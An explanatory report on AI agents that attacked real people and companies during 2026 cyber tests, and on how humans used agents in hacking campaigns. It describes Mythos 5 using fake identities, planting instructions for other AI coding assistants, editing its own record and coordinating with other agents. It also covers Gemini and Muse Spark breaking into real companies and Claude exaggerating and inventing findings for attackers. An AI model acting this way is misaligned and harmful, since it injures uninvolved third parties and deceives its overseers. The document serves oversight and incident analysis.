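The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on two simulated networks between 25 and 28 July. It gave them internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. According to its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, AISI never told the agents to stay within the simulated network or to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary with models that had had safety training.

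AISI counted 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs between them.

The most serious case was another attempted supply-chain attack, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. It also hid instructions where other people's AI coding assistants might read and follow them, and sent files and messages to real people through a file-transfer service. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos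 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours.

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected that it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases the attempt nearly succeeded and that people's vigilance stopped it, rather than a technical barrier. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed that data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. By then the activity had been going on for up to three days.

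In its September assessment, which did not cover this case, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that its models had neither hidden their actions nor worked with other agents. But at AISI, Mythos 5 edited the record of what it had done and left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, along with directions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found the accounts and used them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model had deliberately published its own login details for this purpose. Separate agents at OpenAI had also begun to cooperate through traces that others left behind.

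AISI accepts that its choices helped cause this. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to think it could solve the challenge only by going out of bounds. But agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed for the intended solution, so an impossible task cannot fully explain the behaviour.

Anthropic responded cautiously at first. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic's August statement that the case showed "the need for a broader conversation" about testing capable agents safely. By 23 October Anthropic was much harsher, and its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

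### Telling the model that its target was real

At first AISI could not say whether Mythos 5 knew that it was dealing with real people. iTnews reports that the model had reasoned that it was probably in 2026 and that GitHub was "genuinely real". Yet it still treated the developers as characters in the test, calling them "personas". AISI (2026) published a summary of its follow-up research, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on the same day as Anthropic. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a technical report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), gives the full results.

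Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, because they can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information to it. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the model was on the real internet. The researchers then let the model continue against simulated websites. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

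With about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but its behaviour did not change. Even with all 16 edits, it carried on with the attack in every run. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

An explicit prohibition therefore stopped most of the attacks, while facts about who would be harmed stopped none. In Anthropic's replays, Opus 4.7 had similarly responded to a ban on access but not to proof that the business was real. One result seems to conflict with this, since a plain statement that a system was live had kept Mythos 5 from uploading its package by the original route. The position of the statement may explain the difference. Anthropic showed it to the model just before the model acted, whereas AISI's edits were part of a long summary of earlier work, and Anthropic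 had found that even clear reminders lose much of their effect within a few steps.

Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 often justified treating the maintainer as simulated by pointing to a project file containing instructions for Claude, from which it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent. A human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they tested. All 15 were arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and the researchers saw no equally bad argument that the maintainer was real. Carelessness alone would probably have produced errors in both directions.

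In the replays, models that went on to attack had reasoned about harm to real people in 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. Because they sometimes considered the harm and attacked anyway, the headline of Arghire (2026), *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, is a little too simple.

Mythos 5 was the worst case, but Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all Anthropic's. The newer Opus 5.5 never attacked, but this may be partly because it more often suspected that the researchers were testing its behaviour.

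That suspicion is a problem for all these experiments, because a model may behave well because it has noticed the test, or badly because it has correctly noticed that nobody can get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to mean much. They still advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence when a model says it is in a simulation, since Mythos 5 said the same in July when real people were involved.

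AISI did test GPT-6 Astra on a separate set of 100 simulated challenges, which measure whether a model will attack software belonging to uninvolved third parties. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra did so more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Newer models therefore won't necessarily show the improvement that Anthropic measured between Mythos 5 and its successors.

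## What did Meta and Google report about their own models?

Irregular, the outside company whose tests had left Claude models connected to the internet, made the same mistake with models from Meta and Google. On 5 August 2026 Meta confirmed one break-in, and on 18 September Google confirmed three, in both cases only after journalists had the story. Their first statements were only a few sentences long, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI published long technical accounts. Most of the public detail about the Meta and Google cases therefore comes from spokespeople and unnamed sources.

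### Meta's model

The Information reported the Meta case first. Meta then confirmed to other outlets that a misconfiguration by Irregular had "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet" during an evaluation. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) identified the model as Muse Spark. The Information identified it more specifically as Muse Spark 1.1, which Gizmodo repeated.

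Accounts of what the model broke into vary. Meta said in a statement carried by CTV News that the model had exploited a vulnerability in "a third-party service". Gizmodo called the target another company's website. The Information reported that the model had also made changes to the company's internal system, which would make the case more serious because such changes can do damage even if nothing is taken. Meta's quoted statement does not mention any changes.

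The model evidently used a connection that Irregular had left open. Irregular told CNN that the case "did not involve a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and blamed "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. Irregular has a reason to play down what happened, but it also accepted that its own set-up was at fault, which matches Meta's explanation. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) wrote that the model "accessed the internet on its own", which makes the case sound like an escape.

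Meta's comparison with "previously-reported instances with other companies" was imprecise. Fortune (2026) quoted it just after describing how OpenAI's agents escaped a secure environment and attacked Hugging Face, so a reader could easily have thought Meta's model had also escaped. Meta's case is much closer to Anthropic's cases and to the one in which an OpenAI model attacked a real website during a different Irregular exercise. In its July account, which Willison quotes, Anthropic says Claude got in by "basic techniques", such as exploiting weak passwords. The vulnerability in Meta's case may have been just as simple, but the early reports do not describe it.

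Irregular discovered the break-in and told Meta. It is not clear whether the affected company had noticed anything, or what Meta told it. Gizmodo said outsiders did not know what the model had been trying to do. Meta said it was still investigating and promised "a full retrospective once we have all the facts".

The timing makes it unlikely that AI companies were announcing hacks to get attention after the Hugging Face case. CPO Magazine reported that suspicion and thought Meta's lack of detail did not help dispel it. But Meta spoke only after The Information had published, and a company looking for publicity would probably have said more. Google already knew about its own cases at the time and was not discussing them publicly.

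### Gemini and the three companies

Gemini's break-ins happened in May. The *Wall Street Journal* reported them on 18 September, and Google confirmed them the same day. Sabin (2026) explained in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Irregular had been running a capture-the-flag exercise in which Gemini had to retrieve information from a fictional company's software. The fictional company shared its name with a real one, and Gemini targeted the real one. In one case it guessed passwords until one worked. In the other two it found working credentials in a public repository.

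The reports disagree about how many names clashed. Sabin describes one fictional company that shared its name with a real one, as does *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026). *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* (Kitson, 2026) describes several, which more easily explains break-ins at three separate companies. Similar clashes had led an OpenAI model and Claude Opus 4.7 to real targets in Irregular's tests. Irregular could have avoided at least some of these attacks by checking whether the names were already in use.

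Other evidence is against Kitson's claim that Gemini "bypassed testing safeguards" and repeatedly broke out of Irregular's sandboxes. Irregular told the *Journal* that Gemini was not supposed to have internet access but had it by accident, and confirmed to Sabin that the cause was the same as in the other developers' cases. Gemini therefore did not have to get past any controls to leave the test, though it did get past the real companies' logins.

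Irregular may not have been solely at fault. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they expected the tests to run differently. The same source described such evaluations as "typically internet-enabled". CNN's source said that some test environments allow limited internet access to imitate real threats. Anthropic had also blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. If the two sides never agreed on what a model was allowed to access, correcting one setting would not be enough to prevent a repeat.

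Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave a simpler explanation in November. He told Bloomberg that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular fixed this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). He presumably meant the day Irregular learned of the problem. Claude models had been reaching the internet through its tests since at least April, and Gemini did so in May, but Irregular says it notified the AI companies only in late July.

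### Google's case for saying nothing

Google knew about the break-ins for about seven weeks before it confirmed them. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that the company learned of them at the end of July and felt it did not need to disclose them publicly. According to the *Journal* passage that Willison quotes, Google's reasons were that Gemini had not harmed the companies and had ended each intrusion as soon as it determined that the target was real.

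Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said Gemini had guessed credentials for "websites it thought were part of the test". She added, "In all three of these instances, the model stopped." Kerns quotes her as saying Gemini "acted appropriately" and reports that it took no information from the companies.

If Google is right, Gemini behaved better than the other models in Irregular's tests. In just one of Anthropic's four cases, the model stopped after identifying its target as real. Willison joked that Gemini was "apparently less determined than other models", which is a good quality in a model that has strayed outside its test.

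But Anthropic's experience is a reason not to rely on Google's summary alone. Only one Anthropic model stopped, and when researchers replayed its run, it seldom backed off promptly. Three good outcomes out of three are more encouraging than one, but outsiders would need the transcripts, and preferably similar replays, to tell whether Gemini stops reliably.

Google's "immediately" is measured from when Gemini recognised a real company, which was after it had got in. The accounts of Google's statement do not say how long Gemini had been inside by then, or what made it realise. Both details affect whether it "acted appropriately", because logging in and leaving on seeing a stranger's name would be a brief mistake, while exploring for hours before stopping would be careless.

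Google's view that harmless intrusions do not need a public announcement has some merit, provided that the owners know about them. Adkins said that Google had "ensured the three entities were made aware", though she is not quoted as saying when. But if developers publish only the intrusions that cause harm, outsiders cannot work out how often models stop by themselves. Google's three cases would have been useful evidence in August, when Anthropic and AISI were trying to establish whether models knowingly attack real targets.

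### What the two companies left out

The table compares the cases as the first reports described them.

| | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed break-ins | One | Three |
| Model | Muse Spark, reportedly version 1.1 | Gemini, version not given |
| When the break-in happened | Not given | May 2026 |
| Route to the internet | Connection left open by mistake | Connection left open by mistake |
| Way into the company | Unspecified vulnerability | Guessed password once, exposed credentials twice |
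| Effect on the company | Reported changes to an internal system | Reportedly no information taken |
| Whether the company was told | Not stated | Yes, date not given |
| Whether cyber safeguards were off | Not stated | Not stated |

Google gave more facts than Meta but took longer to do so. Like Anthropic, neither company named the companies that were hacked, which is reasonable if naming them would attract other attackers. Meta and Google also did not say whether they had switched off their models' cyber safeguards, which is harder to understand. They probably had, since the practice is common and Anthropic did so in Irregular's tests. Knowing this would help to show whether the released versions of these models might behave the same way.

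It is also unclear how widely each company searched. Anthropic had searched its own transcripts and called on other laboratories to review theirs. Meta said it had heard about its case from Irregular, and Google evidently learned of its three in the same round of notifications. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a review of Irregular's own evaluations, which would not cover tests that Meta or Google ran themselves or gave to another contractor. Neither company is quoted as saying it had carried out a search like Anthropic's, so the known break-ins, one involving Meta and three involving Google, may not be the only ones.

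Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the testing failures at leading AI companies came from faulty environments that years-old security standards could have prevented, and that the models had not outsmarted anyone. This account fits how Muse Spark and Gemini got online, but it does not explain what they did next. Meta's early statements do not indicate whether Muse Spark recognised that its target was real. Thallam also suggests that Congress could require companies to report such incidents. Under such a rule, the public would not have had to rely on leaks to learn about either company's case.

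### Cases at other developers

Few cases are documented beyond these companies, and outsiders reported most of them. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, listed one in a brief covering August 2026. Its summary says Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, "exploited a sandbox misconfiguration to access external resources". This suggests Kimi K3 took advantage of a set-up error, as Muse Spark and Gemini did, though "exploited" could mean anything from using an open connection to working around a faulty barrier. The summary does not say who ran the sandbox or whether the model broke into anyone's systems, so it does not establish a hack like those by Muse Spark and Gemini.

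For xAI and two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, the evidence is the October work by Transluce's volunteers, which established no successful break-in.

Another case from October involved a different testing company, Trajectory Labs. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events during an outside alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff, but reached no private data. Irregular's faulty set-up therefore cannot explain every such case, and agents were still reaching outsiders during tests more than two months after the summer's disclosures.

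Other developers have reported few cases, but that is only weak evidence that their models have behaved better. Google had known about three cases since July, and none was publicly known until 18 September.

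## How have people used AI agents in hacking campaigns?

Hinton's warning covers attacks directed by people as well as attacks by rogue agents, and people who describe a "wave" of AI hacking can mean either. Since 2025, spies, thieves and at least one political activist have chosen the victims themselves and used agents to do much of the hacking.

Hinton names no campaign of this kind in the press accounts of the Guardian interview. But he has called misuse by bad actors "already here", with cyberattacks as one example, and "very different from the risk of AI itself becoming a bad actor", according to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*. The article then adds its own example, a Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic had reported in November 2025. Hinton probably wasn't thinking of that campaign, because Fortune had already run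 a version of the story in August 2025, before the campaign came to light.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software, to break into organisations in several countries. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

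The operators entered a target into their software, which split the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the agents could not see the larger attack. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing clients' defences. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, but this story deceived it for long enough to start the campaign.

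From there the agents mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. People approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided what data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, the agents spent one to four hours breaking in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, extracting a database took the agents two to six hours and a person five to twenty minutes. People therefore contributed at most about a seventh of the working time in these examples.

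Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80% to 90% of the tactical work overall. It bases this on the pace and volume of requests, which peaked at several operations per second, but does not explain how it turned them into a percentage. The figure measures the amount of work rather than its importance, and the 10% to 20% left to people included the decisions to break in and to steal.

Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as new discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

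Some researchers urged caution about the case because of "limited independent validation", according to the training company AI CERTs, which does not name them. Their complaint has some merit, because Anthropic's report does not name a victim, give an exact number of breaches, or list indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other defenders search their own records for the same intruder. Anthropic could see only what the group did through Claude, so its estimate of the agents' share of the work would be too high if the operators also did some by hand. The company also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that defenders need AI such as Claude to keep up.

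MITRE, an American non-profit, lists the campaign in its public catalogue of hacking techniques. The entry follows Anthropic's account closely and adds no evidence of its own, though it describes the group a little more cautiously, as a "likely China nexus" actor. Anthropic's next big threat report, in September 2026, partly answered the complaint by listing indicators of compromise for several campaigns. But those were later campaigns, and the evidence for the 2025 campaign still comes mainly from Anthropic.

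### State spies, extortionists and a lone activist

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found that by then every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the way of working it had seen in 2025, partly because free software now reproduces much of the set-up. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) described the people involved as often "overseers rather than hands-on operators", though this fits some of the campaigns better than others.

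One campaign was an espionage operation that Anthropic connects with Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with the Russian state. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reported that the operation "hit" more than 20 government and defence organisations, but Anthropic was counting targets, including some that may have appeared only in the group's planning or reconnaissance. Most were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and the group was especially interested in military drones.

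In this operation, a person chose each target, while agents prepared deceptive emails, ran some of the commands on victims' systems and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic gives no percentage for the agents' share of the work. Agents also monitored whether security products detected the group's malware, and when one did, they rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. Defenders have long relied on detection to slow attackers down, because skilled people used to need a lot of time to build new tools. Anthropic argues that AI has now pushed this burden back onto defenders, "at least in theory".

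The group stole email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, and copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone parts. It also took a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. It broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach particular guests, including Ukrainian officials. Microsoft had described the hotel method in a July report, so Anthropic is not the only source for it.

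Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private, left more to their agents in a series of thefts. The operators often didn't understand the systems they were stealing from. They would set a general goal, such as retrieving data from a broad set of targets, and the agents would explore each system, write whatever programs they needed and carry on until they had finished.

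One affiliate broke into a software provider and used its access to take data from about 200 of the provider's customers. The affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. "AI agents performed nearly all of the work," Anthropic wrote. The thieves took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from another technology company and posted it on a public website to force the company to pay. At an energy company, they claimed they could control the current of electric car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic reports only the claim, but if it is true, this is the closest any of these campaigns came to the kind of attack on electricity that Hinton described.

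The activist, a French-speaking hacker working alone, targeted 42 organisations in the spring of 2026, including European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, and broke into at least 14. Agents did the reconnaissance, reviewed code and checked findings from different AI models. Claude also helped the hacker develop an attack on a zero-day vulnerability in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. The attack worked on at least four sites. The stolen material included lists of party donors, applications from students (some of them children), and about 140,000 records with people's political opinions. The hacker combined it with data from older breaches and published a dark web service where visitors could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement.

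Banning a hacker's AI account does little good if the hacker can switch to somebody else's. The activist ran the campaign for a month on stolen keys to other customers' accounts, which also disguised the traffic as theirs. ShinyHunters affiliates found AI keys on a victim's systems and used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Most of these attacks used familiar methods, such as stolen credentials and systems that nobody had updated. Agents mainly reduced the work involved, so one person could attack many targets at once, including some that would not have been worth the effort before. Anthropic separately studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse, a sample that includes only people it caught. It found that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they organised AI agents rather than for their technical skill.

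Campaigns in which agents do more of the work are not necessarily more harmful. Anthropic notes that several of the most serious break-ins in its September report came from operations that a person directed at every step. It also chose its cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence of how common such campaigns are. A group that runs an openly published model on its own machines may leave no record with the model's developer, so reports like this could miss its activity entirely.

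The hackers in Anthropic's report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, and credits this to added safeguards. Mythos 5, which behaved worst in Anthropic's reconstructions of the rogue cases, therefore played no known part in these campaigns. After stealing AI keys from one vendor, a Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to get access to an unreleased Claude model.

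### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. People began to connect the theft with AI before much was known about it. The next day, the commentator Eric Schiffer told Fox Business that it signalled a coming "bloodbath of AI hacking" (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*). Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) took this as blaming AI for the breach. But Zhao was talking about hacking in general, and he has an obvious reason to prefer an explanation that makes the attackers sound formidable.

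Binance's own findings, published on 3 November, describe a fairly traditional confidence trick. In June, an engineer on the exchange's wallet team was trying to install an AI coding tool when he clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software, according to *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026). Binance detected the problem and replaced his computer and credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with.

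In September they posed as a company that did not exist and approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews they asked him to download a coding test that contained malicious software. On 20 October they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to attack the service that authorises transfers. Within four minutes they had drained 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP, before moving on to bitcoin and others (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

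Landymore's headline misleadingly blames the theft on employees' "vibe coding", or having an AI model write software from plain instructions. The June download was not an AI tool, although the engineer had been looking for one, and the thieves still needed the fake interview to get back in.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the attack was new because the victim, rather than the attacker, had AI. He told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the rest of the attack used classic methods, including the fake recruiter, the malicious file and the reused credentials. "None of it required a model," he said. Cybore sells a product that detects suspicious activity on video calls, so Segal too has a commercial interest in how people understand the theft, but the steps Binance described support his argument.

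Still, the thieves may have used AI where they didn't need it. Landymore wonders whether they used it to fabricate the personal photos and videos that helped win the engineer's trust, but has no evidence that they did. This may be hard to establish because Binance says the attackers destroyed their tools and traces as they went. The laundering was certainly automated. The thieves, or people working with them, made about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets, according to figures from the analysis company Elliptic in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). Elliptic's co-founder, Tom Robinson, thought this was probably ordinary automation supervised by people, not an AI agent.

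On 31 October, within days of the theft, the FBI said that North Korea "was responsible" (quoted in Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). It linked the attack to a North Korean hacking operation known as TraderTraitor. North Korea denied the accusation. The FBI also published the cryptocurrency addresses that it says the thieves were using, which helps companies block the money but doesn't show how investigators identified the thieves. The accusation is plausible, since the FBI had already blamed the same group for stealing $1.4 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025, but it isn't evidence that AI carried out the theft.

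The Binance break-in is a poor example of an AI hacking wave because the only known use of AI was one step in a five-month operation, and it is unclear whether the internal tool acted as an agent or simply did what the intruders asked. The break-in does show that a company's own AI tools can help anyone who gets hold of an employee's computer. That risk will grow as companies give these tools more access.

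### Whose target, and whose aim

To the victim, an attack directed by a person can look much like one by a rogue agent. Hugging Face could not tell at first who was behind the intrusion. In both kinds of attack, agents worked in parallel, collected credentials and left information for later sessions. OpenAI expects human attackers to copy what its agents did.

The simplest way to tell an attack directed by people from one by rogue agents is to ask who chose the target. People chose the targets in the 2025 espionage campaign and in the Russian operation, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face found the company themselves. This test is becoming less clear as people delegate more. In another operation in Anthropic's report, Chinese-speaking hackers ran agents that searched for exposed systems and used the findings from each round to add targets for the next. A person had set the scope of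 the search but may not have picked each organisation on the list.

Asking whose aim the attack served is more reliable. The Chinese-speaking hackers wanted the systems their agents found, and the ShinyHunters affiliates wanted data they could sell or hold for ransom. But OpenAI had no use for the Hugging Face credentials that its agents stole to pass a test.

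## What did the developers do afterwards?

Most of the rogue cases happened in tests that the developers ran or commissioned, so the developers had to change their own practices rather than close users' accounts, as they can when people use a model to hack. OpenAI and Anthropic paused their riskiest work, and in August both published long lists of technical changes. OpenAI was much slower to warn the Australian government about the Medicare break-in. Outsiders have checked only part of what either company promised.

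### Stopping the activity

OpenAI began ending its ExploitGym runs on the evening of 19 July. The next day it blocked the test from running, cut its research sandboxes off from the internet and barred them from the package service. The internal research model took longer to deal with. OpenAI says in its technical report that by 23 July it had shut down all work using that family of models and locked down their weights, the learned numbers needed to run them. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the research model and of others derived from it. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July, ten days after the first alert.

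OpenAI moved the weights to restricted storage and began re-encrypting them. This made the model harder to steal or to restart by accident, but it prevented the METR and Redwood Research investigators from questioning it. Because OpenAI kept the weights, it could still let outsiders run the model later.

OpenAI also slowed work unrelated to ExploitGym. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company planned to release. The company had also stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use online tools, and was restarting them one type at a time. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Sam Altman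 said it "is a good time to slow down", and Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety work, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

OpenAI slowed down partly because of the attack and partly because it had early evidence that Astra, its next planned model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company stressed its new measures were "not simply a reaction" to the breach. It is therefore hard to say how much the Hugging Face breach alone would have slowed OpenAI down.

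Anthropic paused its hacking tests of unreleased models after it began its own review on 23 July. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it paused internal tests only briefly, and by 31 August it had also restarted external tests under new rules. It suspended riskier training exercises for several weeks, and some were still suspended at the end of August because nobody had reviewed them yet.

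Anthropic did not withdraw Claude Mythos 5, the model behind its most worrying case and the AISI case. On 31 August, some partners still had access to it without cyber safeguards, and Anthropic was still writing rules for its use.

### Telling those affected

OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and told the public a day later. In a 28 July update to that announcement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services during the attack. They used one to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI promised to keep notifying the owners of affected services directly.

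OpenAI did not promptly notify the victim in the most serious case that followed. The agency behind Australia's Medicare portal learned of the break-in 29 days after OpenAI had documented it. During that time, OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, but the only other affected organisations it covered were those that agents had reached during that attack.

The August plan only partly addresses this delay. It says OpenAI will clarify who decides on notifying affected parties "where appropriate", but sets no deadline. By contrast, OpenAI aims to alert its own staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring finds something concerning.

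Anthropic told the first three organisations on 27 July, four days after it started looking. It says that by 9 September it had notified everyone affected by its four cases. Anthropic responded faster than OpenAI did in Australia, though it had far fewer organisations to identify and contact. It also promised to publish regularly what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it will report and when.

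Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, met OpenAI's executives and asked for "radical transparency", including releasing the attack's details for others to study. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he also wanted $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences. OpenAI published a detailed account a month later. It also admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders access to its models' hacking capabilities. This may help with the problem Hugging Face had in July, when commercial models refused to analyse its logs. OpenAI's plan of action does not mention the $100 million.

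Hugging Face mostly repaired the weaknesses the agents had used, and it also sped up alerts to its staff. JFrog, which makes the package service, fixed flaws that OpenAI had reported. OpenAI says it and JFrog reproduced the problems together and tested the patches. JFrog's fixes also protect other organisations that install the updates.

Neither Meta nor Google described changes to its own testing in its first statements, and the only known correction in their cases was Irregular's.

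### Letting outsiders investigate

On 28 July METR called on AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents like these and to let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the most serious ones. For a report in May, it had already collected 44 cases in which agents from major developers knowingly acted against their users' intentions. Some had escaped from sandboxes or fabricated results, according to The Decoder.

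METR wanted these investigations to establish what the agents did, which safeguards were on, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. It wanted investigators to then look for the cause in the model's training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would remove it. METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

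The METR and Redwood investigation at OpenAI was of the narrower kind. The agreement Anthropic announced on 9 September is closer to what METR had asked for, though the announcement leaves several terms open.

| What METR asked for | What OpenAI allowed | What Anthropic announced |
|---|---|---|
| Running the models involved | Not the internal research model | Not stated |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, nearly all from 7 July or later | Transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents |
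| Interviews with staff | Staff answered questions | Staff may share confidential information |
| Searches of training data | Training was outside the scope | Not stated |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site | Eight weeks at first, with possible extensions |

OpenAI also excluded its own investigation and its planned remedies from the scope of the outside review. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. Both reports came out on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives their lengths as 37 pages for OpenAI's and 91 for the outsiders'. The outsiders' report supports much of OpenAI's account of how the agents behaved, but it isn't an endorsement of what OpenAI did next.

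OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to confirm its key findings. CrowdStrike was helping OpenAI's lawyers, so its work was a useful technical check but not an independent investigation.

Critics objected mainly to OpenAI's control over the terms of the investigation. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted legislators to consider requiring such investigations after serious incidents if companies would not volunteer. In his letter of 9 September, Blumenthal accused OpenAI of "taking steps to limit independent accountability" and asked whether it had restricted the investigators' access.

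METR had already defended the arrangement in its report. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data. METR thought it valuable to bring in outsiders while a company was still investigating, and called the exercise "an excellent precedent". It also said that OpenAI, to protect its intellectual property, had limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning.

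The return visits are good evidence that OpenAI wanted more than a quick endorsement. They also support the critics' point, since it was OpenAI's choice to give the investigators the fuller data. METR cannot demand this kind of access and relies on good relations with developers to get it.

Republican US senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September, according to Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*. He gave OpenAI's Sam Altman until 1 October to answer 16 questions about the incident and the company's response, midian182 reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate on 30 September.

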